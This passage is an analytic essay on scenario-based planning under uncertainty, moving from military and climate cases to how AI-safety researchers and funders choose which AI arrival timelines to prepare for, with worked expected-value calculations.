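*Written evidence submitted by Department of Health and Social Care (EMD0052)* calls the department's new method a "capabilities-based approach", because no one can predict what the next pathogen will be like. The phrase comes from military planning. Paul Davis, the RAND analyst who thinks showing policymakers a list of assumptions is not enough, has spent much of his career arguing against what he calls point scenarios. A point scenario fixes every important assumption about a war, such as the enemy, the length of the warning and the help that allies will give, so it describes only one of many possible wars.

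In a 2012 paper for RAND, Davis gives an example of two strategies, A and B, that are both likely to succeed in the standard case. He draws a diagram for each, with two uncertain factors as the axes. These could be, for instance, how late the warning comes and how many of an ally's airfields are out of use. Each point is a different situation, and the standard case is in the lower left corner, where both factors are mild. Davis colours each point according to whether the strategy would probably succeed, might succeed or would probably fail. As conditions get worse, A soon fails, while B still has a chance across most of the diagram.

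If strategy A is slightly cheaper, an analyst who tests the strategies only in the standard case will recommend it, and the recommendation will look rigorous. Davis therefore advises policymakers to care more about hedges than about the last bit of fine-tuning for the standard case. In capabilities-based planning, planners apply this advice by asking which forces would be useful against a wide range of enemies and circumstances, then choosing among them within a budget.

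Area on the diagram does not represent probability. Strategy B covers more of the diagram, but if nearly all the likely wars are close to the lower left corner, the extra coverage may be worth little. How much to spend on B depends on how likely the harsher conditions are and how bad a defeat would be.

### The Taiwan scenario

American defence planning now concentrates on one war, a large Chinese invasion of Taiwan by sea. *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* (Lee, 2025) describes how planners picture a short, decisive conflict in which American forces respond quickly and stop the landing. Supporters of this focus call the invasion the worst case and argue that if the armed forces can win this war, they can probably handle anything less demanding.

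Lee, a political scientist at RAND, thinks much of this is sensible. The danger is serious and could arise soon, so she wants the Pentagon to buy as many weapons for stopping an invasion as it can. The choice also reflects a political judgement about American interests and limited resources, so it is much less arbitrary than picking one AI timeline out of several that fit the data equally well.

She objects that the scenario now dominates decisions it doesn't suit. Planners who expect a short war have little reason to build the factories and stockpiles that a long one would need. They can also assume away the hardest problems, such as supplying troops while the enemy attacks the supply lines. China might strike American ports, fight in the Indian Ocean or keep up pressure for years without open war. If America prepares for only one kind of war, China can also concentrate on that one instead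 of guarding against several.

The worst-case argument has the same flaw as the British assumption about influenza. Preparing for the hardest case covers the others only if they are easier versions of the same problem. A long blockade could involve less fighting per day than an invasion and still defeat a force that had only enough missiles for three weeks. The influenza pandemic in the risk assessment had a higher death toll than Covid-19, but it called for different measures.

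But single scenarios have sometimes served the American armed forces well. In the Cold War they helped the army develop AirLand Battle, its doctrine for fighting the Soviet Union in Europe. That war never came, but Lee gives scenario-based planning part of the credit for the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. Training and equipment for one war may be useful in another if the two are similar enough. She also credits net assessment, a different method that compares two rivals' strengths and weaknesses over many years and helped lead to stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons.

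The Taiwan scenario is also a much poorer guide to whether a weapon is worth the money if it takes many years to build. A missile that the Pentagon can buy next year may suit the scenario very well, but a submarine that takes a decade or more to design and build will serve in a world that nobody can describe in such detail. Lee suggests keeping the scenario and adding others set in different places and periods. China has not invaded Taiwan, so her criticism does not rely on hindsight, but it also cannot be tested against an outcome.

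### Can uncertainty justify any budget?

Writing after the collapse of the Soviet Union, Conetta and Knight (1998) objected in *Dueling with Uncertainty* that planners who have to prepare for many possible wars can always find a reason to spend more. An industry newsletter had predicted that the Pentagon's budget would fall to about $150 billion by 1996, but the defence secretary wanted to keep it at $250 billion or slightly more, about 77 percent of its 1991 level. Conetta and Knight attribute this to a new kind of budget defender, the "uncertainty hawk", who can justify spending without naming a dangerous enemy, because the next one is unknown. They trace the idea to RAND and quote Davis among its supporters.

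In its 1997 review, the Pentagon described a set of surprise scenarios, or "wild cards", that were each improbable, but argued that at least one of them would more likely than not happen. That could easily be right. If there are 14 independent surprises, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. But nobody knows which one it will be, so a country that wants to be ready has to prepare for all 14, and each preparation still has only a 5 percent chance of being needed.

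Conetta and Knight make a similar calculation for the policy of keeping enough forces to fight two regional wars at almost the same time. They put the cost of the second war's forces at perhaps $50 billion a year. America had fought three major regional wars since 1945, and two at once would be much rarer, so the country might spend $3 trillion over 60 years on something it needed once. They accept that this could still be worthwhile if a delay in fighting the second war would be a national catastrophe, but they don't think any plausible war of the 1990s met that condition.

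Their forecasts have a mixed record. They cited analysts who expected no military to equal America's for at least two decades, and one who thought China might become a major military power between 2020 and 2050, which looks reasonable now. But they also argued that unconventional warfare had limited potential against America unless a superpower supported it. The attacks of September 2001 came three years later, followed by long and costly insurgencies in Afghanistan and Iraq. A planner who dropped every scenario that seemed unlikely in 1998 would have been badly prepared for the next decade.

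The objection is most convincing when planners use scenarios to set the size of a budget, because they can imagine any number of dangers. It is less convincing when the budget is fixed first and scenarios only help to divide it, because every hedge then has to replace something else. Davis's approach is closer to this second use. In his paper for RAND, planners compare whole portfolios of forces and look for one that deals with a variety of challenges at an acceptable cost. Conetta and Knight accept the use of unusual scenarios to identify warning signs, but they insist that likelihood matters when money is limited, whereas Hallett advises giving it less weight.

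Adding scenarios can also fail because the process becomes too cumbersome. From 2002 the Pentagon ran a programme, later called Support for Strategic Analysis, that gave the army, navy and air force a shared collection of scenarios and data. It disappointed the leaders it was meant to help. Michael Fitzsimmons, in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), largely blames how the Pentagon organised the work, which became too slow and cumbersome for exploring unfamiliar futures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, came to a similar conclusion that year. It found that the scenarios were so detailed that officials struggled to keep them up to date, and that the services rarely used them to test alternatives to their planned forces. Officials have little incentive to run such tests when their budgets depend on a particular ship or aircraft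 that might prove useless in some scenarios.

### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

The British officials used a worst case as their only pandemic scenario. Climate researchers made almost the opposite mistake in many studies by treating an extreme case as the expected future.

RCP8.5 is one of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers published in 2011 to give climate modellers a common set of inputs. The number in its name is the extra heating in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The other pathways were 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0. The four covered the range in the published literature, and nobody assigned them probabilities. RCP8.5 was near the top of that range, at roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Its assumptions were a large population, slow income growth, modest technical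 progress and heavy use of coal.

RCP8.5 became "business as usual" partly because it contained no climate policy, which made it seem the natural comparison for a world that cut its emissions. It was also convenient, because the effects of strong heating are easy to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. Modelling groups gave priority to RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, so researchers who studied crops or floods had plenty of RCP8.5 results to use, and many described them as what would happen if the world carried on as before.

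In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, a comment in Nature in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating RCP8.5 as the default scenario. RCP8.5 requires about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with almost 5°C in RCP8.5. Presenting the higher figure as the default could make cutting emissions seem hopeless. They wanted researchers to keep using the pathway to study extreme risks, but to label it an unlikely worst case and say more about how likely each scenario was.

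Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the real total, closer than any other pathway, and argued that it was still the best choice for planning to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain figures for land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were already heading lower. The match is weak evidence because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. METR's early data on AI similarly fitted curves that later diverged widely.

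Two other replies are stronger. In 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed experts on economic growth and calculated a chance of more than 35 percent that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5 by 2100, because the economy might grow much faster than the scenario writers had assumed. The estimate left out new climate policies, but it shows how much depends on the growth forecast. The climate may also react more strongly to a given amount of emissions than expected, for example if thawing soils release more carbon, so a planner can't rule out very high temperatures just because very high emissions are unlikely.

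The label does more harm in projects that have to plan further ahead. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 2.4°C of warming around 2050 under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, and 2.0°C under a middle scenario, SSP2-4.5. For the last two decades of the century, the estimates were 4.4°C and 2.7°C. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2050 could therefore use either scenario without a large error, but someone planning a sea wall for 2100 would get very different answers from the two. Even then, the ranges overlap slightly, since warming could be as high as 3.5°C under SSP2-4.5 and as low as 3.3°C under SSP5-8.5.

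The criticism of RCP8.5 as implausible relies partly on hindsight. Coal use had grown by more than 4 percent a year in the decade before 2011, and a fivefold rise over 90 years requires only about 1.8 percent a year. Few people then expected solar power to become so cheap. Hausfather and Peters were also too confident when they wrote that coal use had probably peaked in 2013. It has reached new records in the 2020s, though it is far below the path to a fivefold increase. The label could have been criticised without hindsight, because anyone who looked up RCP8.5's origins in 2011 could have seen that it was at the high end of the range.

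In 2021 the IPCC judged that recent changes in the energy sector had made emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate model experiments, have since called the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Their highest scenario has lower emissions and is meant for exploring severe risks. A separate medium scenario describes a world that roughly continues its present policies.

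## Reasons to concentrate on one scenario anyway

Most planners who relied on the influenza scenario or on RCP8.5 didn't mean to bet on it. Many people who work on the dangers of advanced AI deliberately concentrate on the scenario in which it arrives soon. They accept that it may well come later, but think their work would do the most good if it came soon.

### How much leverage is enough?

In a reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that leverage, the good a given effort would do if a scenario came true, is higher if AI arrives early. Few people work on the problem today, and if AI arrives early the world will have changed little, so those people can aim their work at companies and techniques they already know. Greenblatt also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that most efforts achieve more when the danger is greater.

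The foundation's payoff table left leverage out, because it gave every scenario the same maximum of 100 points. Suppose a point in the early scenario is worth *k* times as much as a point in the others. The expected values become

emergency measures: 0.28 × 100*k* + 0.35 × 30 = 28*k* + 10.5

mixture: 0.28 × 65*k* + 0.35 × 70 + 0.37 × 65 = 18.2*k* + 48.55

Emergency measures beat the mixture when 9.8*k* exceeds 38.05, or when *k* is more than about 3.9. A foundation whose money would do three times as much good in the early scenario should therefore still choose the mixture. If its money would do five times as much good there, it should spend everything on emergency measures, even though AI will probably arrive later.

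The threshold depends heavily on *p*, the probability of an early arrival. If the two later scenarios keep their relative probabilities, the threshold is about 1.5 × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of early arrival | Leverage at which emergency measures overtake the mixture |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6 |
| 28% | 3.9 |
| 35% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.0 |

Lifland and colleagues' lowest estimate in November was a 35 percent chance before 2028, which would bring the threshold down to 2.8 or less.

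Leverage can favour a late arrival too. The foundation should spend everything on training if its money would do more than about 2.5 times as much good in the late scenario as in the others. A planner who appeals to leverage therefore has to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much more the work would achieve in it, rather than choose 2027 because of a gripping story.

### Leverage depends on the kind of work

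Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the first scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably reaches that point first, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, China may be ahead, and businesses and governments will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

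Some plans suit one AI arrival date better than another. Teaching high school students about AI safety or supporting a politician running for a junior office is worth much less if AI arrives in 2027. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable in that scenario.

To compare the dates more generally, Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens. Each has a value that is the product of two terms:

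preventing takeover: reduction in the risk × value of a future without takeover

improving the future: increase in that value × probability of no takeover

The usual argument for concentrating on early AI is based only on the reduction in risk. But preventing a takeover by AI achieves less if a few people then use AI to seize power.

In the note, Mia and Will separately estimated the value of a future without takeover. Each multiplied the probabilities that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that humanity then reflects and bargains well.

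| Full automation of AI research by | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. The two writers' estimates for the first date differ by a factor of almost five. Their ratios between dates are much closer, and those matter more for this choice. By their estimates, a future without takeover is worth about 1.3 or 1.5 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as in 2027. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points.

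Mia's figures for the first of the four probabilities show why the middle date, 2035, can be the best. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead and, if it does, a 22 percent chance of a coup there. She gives China a 10 percent chance of such a lead and, if it gains one, a 50 percent chance that a tiny group takes control. The total is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. In the 2035 scenario, the risk of an American coup is less than half as high, and the total is about 20 percent. In the 2045 scenario, China is much more likely to lead, and the total rises again.

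Forethought concludes that the best date to prepare for depends on what someone can contribute. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and want to prevent a takeover should probably focus on the earliest scenario, because skilled people will be scarce. Funders with the same aim should look closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. The safety community would also have more time to grow. If its resources grew by 10 to 25 percent a year, as Forethought says the effective altruism community's have, they would be two to six times as large after eight years. People who want to improve the future if no takeover happens should tentatively focus on scenarios more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in those.

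The numbers are too uncertain to base a career decision on. Mia calls her figures for three of the four probabilities "illegible guesses", Will is particularly unsure about one of his, and both say the earliest scenario could easily come out best if they repeated the exercise on another day. The distinction between the two terms is more useful than the estimates because it shows that the same date can offer a funder and a researcher different amounts of leverage. A funder who copies a researcher's choice of scenario may therefore be making a mistake, even if the researcher chose well.

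### A timeline weighted by leverage

In the newsletter Multiplier, tlevin proposes including leverage in the timeline itself, an approach called DIAL (Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage). It starts with when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come before transformative AI arrives and others after. Greenblatt gave rough figures for the share of importance in each period, which tlevin multiplied by leverage and rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

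| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The years before 2029 go from the least important period to the most important, but more than half the weight still falls later.

Tlevin applies the weights to someone who could start work in 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make this person 40 percent more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Before the adjustment for leverage, starting work immediately gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036, and the degree gives 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the final weights, starting work immediately gives 87 points and the degree about 60.

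The multipliers may be badly wrong, as Tlevin acknowledges. Tlevin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. This hardly affects the decision about the degree, because the degree stops being the better choice once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following years.

The foundation's choice is much more sensitive to the starting distribution. With tlevin's final weights, the mixture is worth about 66 points and emergency measures about 51. But if the foundation applies the same multipliers to Kokotajlo's March forecast, the early scenario gets 60 percent of the weight and emergency measures score highest, by about one point. The two starting distributions also measure different things, since Kokotajlo forecast when AI would arrive and Greenblatt estimated when the important decisions would be made.

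The threefold multiplier may also be too high for work on preventing takeover. If it counts only the reduction in risk, Forethought's estimates would lower it to roughly 2, because preventing a takeover in 2027 would save a less valuable future.

### Does work for an early arrival stay useful?

In his reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt gives another argument for concentrating on early AI. He expects most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful, and to do little harm, if AI takes longer. He thinks work aimed at long timelines is usually less useful if AI arrives early. For example, a group that learns to monitor today's AI systems can adapt its methods to later ones, but a research programme that needs ten years will be of little use if AI arrives in two.

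If this is true, the foundation's table undervalues emergency measures, which it gives 30 points in the middle scenario and none in the late one. They would match the mixture without extra leverage if they achieved about 54 points in each of those scenarios. If the foundation's money also did twice as much good in the early scenario, about 40 points in each would be enough.

If the best action in the chosen scenario would also do well in the others, this transfer is a reason to think that the third premise of the argument against acting on one scenario is false. But nobody can know whether an action transfers without looking at the other scenarios. A planner who has checked that emergency measures would still be useful in 2035 has in effect tested the plan against a late arrival.

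Ord replies that some of the most valuable work, such as building new organisations, fields of research and senior careers in government, takes years and can't be postponed. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he accepts that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. But a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best short-term option still does five times as much after losing half its value.

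Ord's essay for Forethought gives examples of slow projects that achieved a great deal. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ten years ago Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded. Most new organisations don't grow like this, so a planner should not assume a tenfold advantage for a project just because it takes a long time.

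Preparing for AI to arrive early can also do harm if it arrives late. Ord warns against compromising one's values to please the people who currently run AI companies and governments, since others may be in charge when AI arrives. He also worries that people who predict imminent upheaval will lose credibility if it doesn't come. Some projects make sense only if AI is further off. He told interviewer Wiblin that there is no point in Europe trying to build its own advanced AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that this could be the most important project of all if transformative AI is ten years away.

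Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than it seems, mainly about how often a slow project is enough better than a quick one to justify the risk that it finishes too late. Ord accepts that today's shortage of people working on AI safety sometimes matters more than that risk. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that work on improving the future, as opposed to preventing takeover, has more leverage on long timelines, though he doesn't currently agree with it and is very uncertain.

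### Thinking through one concrete world

A scenario can be useful even to a planner who doesn't intend to rely on it coming true. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method called nearcasting, which answers strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world similar to today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", in which election forecasters estimate who would win if the vote took place today. Karnofsky proposed the method because planners often face actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop but might do harm under another.

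Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They could delay using a new system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor overtaking them with a less safe one. He could then ask what Magma should test, when it should release a system and what outsiders could do now to help. These questions are almost impossible to answer without specifying who is building the AI, how they train it or how much time they have.

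Karnofsky chose the nearcasting scenario for two reasons, neither of which requires it to be likely. People know much more about the present world than about the world of 2050, and if AI arrives soon, there will be little time to think once events begin. He planned to relax the assumptions afterwards and ask how the answers would change, so a planner who treats Magma's situation as the future leaves out part of the method. He also hoped that people could repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from the differences, although he expected any one nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

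The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a related test. Someone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether any company or government in the story has an obvious reason to behave differently.

Retraining is a simple example. Many workers replaced by machines in the past moved to new kinds of jobs, so governments may expect retraining programmes to help again. But someone writing a scenario in which AI takes over all office work will soon struggle to find jobs for the retrained workers that AI and robots won't soon be able to do as well.

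The test can also show that a policy doesn't address the main danger. Congress might, for example, make AI companies liable for the damage their systems cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a powerful system that it may not be able to control, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to help the company choose between losing control of the system and losing the race. Liability could still help in a scenario where criminals misuse AI and the courts continue to work normally. A policy that fails the test in one scenario can therefore still be useful, especially if it is only meant to solve part of the problem.

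Passing the test isn't enough to justify adopting a policy. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking building firms for a blueprint and cost estimates. The client can reject a firm that has none, but shouldn't hire one just because it has them. A single plausible scenario can show that a policy isn't hopeless, but before adopting it, a planner also needs to know how it would do in other scenarios. The project thinks becoming too attached to one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible scenarios.

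### What Plan A revealed

The AI Futures Project has since applied this method to its own advice in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project says it would arrive in 2030 if they did nothing. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the main recommendation as an international deal in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown".

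Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Governments would prevent AI from speeding up AI research too sharply, make companies publish how they train their systems, and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. They would also make the progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new data centres. Some of these would be in third countries so that attacking them wouldn't start a world war.

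Writing the story changed the project's priorities. According to the AI Futures Project, an early version had the two governments agree to a pause before AI matched the best programmers. The writers then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and concluded that work on it should begin now. They might never have noticed this problem if they had only made a general call for an international agreement.

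The story also shows why the pause can't last indefinitely. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains that inspectors could probably find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent could use them to train a dangerous military AI, but the project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. The length of a safe pause therefore depends partly on how many chips inspectors miss.

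Other people could find gaps more easily because the plan was specific. One critic objected that the AI Futures Project's proposal has plenty of detail on monitoring computers but almost none on how the two countries would make decisions. Tom Davidson worried that a pause would leave large amounts of computing power ready for an even faster race if the deal collapsed. The project's *Plan A* follow-up suggests a version that limits computing power instead of research methods, and calls for further scenarios that change any of the original assumptions.

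Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, rejects this way of making policy. He argues that a detailed scenario makes readers accept its assumptions, that it can be designed to favour a particular outcome, and that its detail makes it seem more coherent than it is. He compares Plan A to a highly leveraged financial bet because it stacks one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that a coherent story is very hard to write, and that many ideas the team liked turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan. It also compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which events quickly overtook but which the Allies couldn't have done without. It concedes that the format makes it hard to tell what the writers expect from what they want.

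Making a story consistent removes some bad ideas, so Krier underestimates what the exercise can achieve. But it can't show which of several consistent stories to plan for. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter counted about five plans that could compete with it, including one that relies on restricting chips rather than research. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance, although Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate.

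Alexander concedes that if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters". Plan A would still matter to a government that had already adopted it, because that government would have given regulators new powers and forced companies to publish their research to prevent a danger that was still decades away. To judge the plan, a government needs to know how much of this it could undo if AI progresses slowly.

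### Specialists in a shared portfolio

The foundation could choose a mixture because it could divide its money, but a researcher can't easily divide a career. Someone who splits each week equally between early AI, the middle scenario and late AI may achieve little in any of them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends specialisation. He argues that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but that individuals don't need to cover them all.

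People also have different opportunities. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official can influence policy immediately, while a new graduate may need years to reach a similar position. Even if they agree about every probability, the official has a good reason, which the graduate lacks, to concentrate on short timelines.

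How many people should choose each scenario depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. Suppose 100 people are available, and the good they do in a scenario is proportional to the square root of the number preparing for it, so that four times as many people do twice as much good. Let *w* be the scenario's probability multiplied by its leverage. If *n* people are already preparing for it, one more adds about

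*w* / (2√*n*).

The best division makes this amount the same for every scenario, since otherwise somebody could do more good by moving to a different one. So *n* should be proportional to *w*².

With Kokotajlo's March probabilities and triple leverage for the early scenario, *w* is 0.84 for early AI, 0.35 for the middle scenario and 0.37 for late AI. The best division of 100 people is then about 73 on early AI, 13 on the middle scenario and 14 on late AI. The group covers all three scenarios even though each person acts on only one.

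The arrangement fails if everyone reasons the same way without checking what the others are doing. Early AI has by far the highest *w*, so all 100 people might choose it, and the group would lose about 14 percent of the good it could have done. The hundredth person on early AI would add 0.04 units, while the first person on late AI would add 0.37, about nine times as much. If leverage were the same in every scenario and everyone chose the most likely one, the loss would be about 36 percent.

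People can easily all plan for the same scenario. They read the same forecasts, apply to the same funders and talk to one another, and a vivid story such as AI 2027 reaches all of them at once. Each may also assume that someone else is planning for the others.

Nobody knows whether the AI safety field has gone beyond hedging against early AI and begun to bet on it. Ord's essay for Forethought suggests that it may have, but he admits that it is hard to see the full range of work. A commenter on the essay thinks the field hedges too little, because much research on problems other than controlling AI would come too late if AI arrived soon, and too few people are trying to delay it. In Multiplier, Tlevin suspects that the field's current division of work isn't far from the DIAL weights. A survey of what people in the field are working on, and when they expect it to be useful, would help settle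 the question.

When a group has divided its people well among scenarios, an individual's choice of scenario can reasonably be partly arbitrary. If late AI and the middle scenario each need one more person, and two equally suitable people are available, they can toss a coin to decide who takes which. The toss is harmless because the group has already decided that both scenarios need someone.

A government has much less freedom to specialise, because its people can't rely on another country's preparations. As Ord told Wiblin, a town beside a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes in ten years or more. The mayor can give these jobs to different teams, but the town needs its own evacuation plan even if the next town has one.

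## Weighing scenarios by probability

A planner can take every plausible scenario into account by giving each one a probability and choosing the action with the highest expected value. The foundation with three scenarios did this when it chose the mixture. But it took its probabilities from one forecaster, and another would have given different ones.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones, meaning a distribution that gives substantial probability to dates from a few years to many decades away.

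1. Informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. None of them clearly has better judgement than the rest.
3. Many of them hold wide distributions themselves.

The disagreement was wide when Ord wrote. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord doesn't think either side is ignoring the evidence, since many people who once expected a very long wait now expect ten or twenty years.

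The second premise is about peers. Someone confident of a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed person who disagrees sees things more clearly. But Ord points out that, between two peers, the other person sees things more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

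For the third premise, Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks simply combining them would be a reasonable approach. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates, every 80 percent interval was at least 50 years wide.

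Wide distributions also make the experts seem further apart than they are. One person says that AI could transform the world in a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but the two claims are compatible, and Ord believes both.

In March 2026, Ord's 80 percent interval for the arrival of transformative AI ran from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. His median of 2038 hadn't changed when Wiblin interviewed him in July, although he said he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months.

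Ord uses a probability distribution over when AI will arrive, so a one in five chance that a new book comes too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. If he had planned on AI arriving in 2028, he would have treated the book as worthless, and if he had planned on 2038, he would have ignored the risk. He also doubted whether *The Precipice* would come out in time before he wrote it, and there turned out to be enough time.

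### How far to defer

In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt agrees that a distribution should be wide but doubts that deferring to other experts should change his own much. He gave AI research and development about a 25 percent chance of being fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. Considering other people's views makes his distribution a little wider and its median later, but it also raises his probability of very early automation.

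He usually publishes numbers close to what he would believe without deferring to others, because he worries about cascades. If people publish forecasts that already include other people's views, anyone who averages those forecasts counts some opinions several times, as the utilities of the Pacific Northwest did with Bonneville's forecasts.

The second premise is also weaker than it was in March. METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives forecasters evidence that nobody had in 2023, so a planner shouldn't give the older forecasts equal weight. But people who have read the assessment still disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. The new evidence supports moving the distribution of arrival dates earlier more clearly than it supports narrowing the distribution.

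Some decisions hardly depend on how far a planner defers to other forecasters. Averaging Ord's one in five with Greenblatt's one in two gives a 35 percent chance of arrival within five years, if their somewhat different milestones are treated as the same. The book's expected value is then 65 percent of what it would be worth if it came out in time. If Ord's next-best project is worth half as much as a book that comes out in time, he should write the book at any probability below 50 percent, which includes his own estimate and any average of the two. At Greenblatt's 50 percent the two projects tie. He should drop the book only if he comes to think the chance is higher than 50 percent, as some forecasters now do.

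### When the probabilities decide the answer

Planning for a single scenario can leave a planner more wrong than assigning imprecise probabilities to several, even though both choices may seem arbitrary. A planner who gives a 2035 scenario a probability of 10 percent when 15 would be better still takes it into account, while acting only on a 2027 scenario means treating 2035 as impossible, which no evidence supports.

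Using a distribution also removes one source of arbitrariness. The most likely scenario depends on how the planner divides up the future, but an action's expected value doesn't. If the planner merges two periods into one scenario, adding their probabilities and averaging their payoffs weighted by probability, every action keeps the same expected value.

But the best action can still depend on the probabilities. Suppose the foundation's money does three times as much good if AI arrives before 2029. The table shows the expected value of the foundation's two best actions for four probabilities of an early arrival. The ratio between the probabilities of the two later scenarios stays the same throughout.

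| Chance of early arrival | Emergency measures | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (roughly Ord's) | 43 | 80 |
| 28% (Kokotajlo's in March) | 95 | 103 |
| 35% (lowest of the November forecasts) | 115 | 112 |
| 65% (highest of the November forecasts) | 200 | 150 |

These forecasts concern slightly different milestones and dates, but they show the problem. The best action changes at about 33 percent. Near that point the two actions are almost equally good, so a foundation that can't decide between 28 and 35 percent risks losing only a few points. A foundation that can't decide between 10 and 65 percent could lose 37 points if it errs in one direction or 50 if it errs in the other.

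Giving every scenario the same probability doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the foundation divides up the scenarios. With three scenarios, each gets a third, and emergency measures and the mixture tie at 110 points. If the foundation splits the late scenario in two, an early arrival gets a quarter and the mixture wins. If it merges the two later scenarios, an early arrival gets a half and emergency measures win. Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. Greaves illustrates the difficulty in *Cluelessness* with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The chance that its cover is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are all the colours a cover could have.

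### One probability or a set of them

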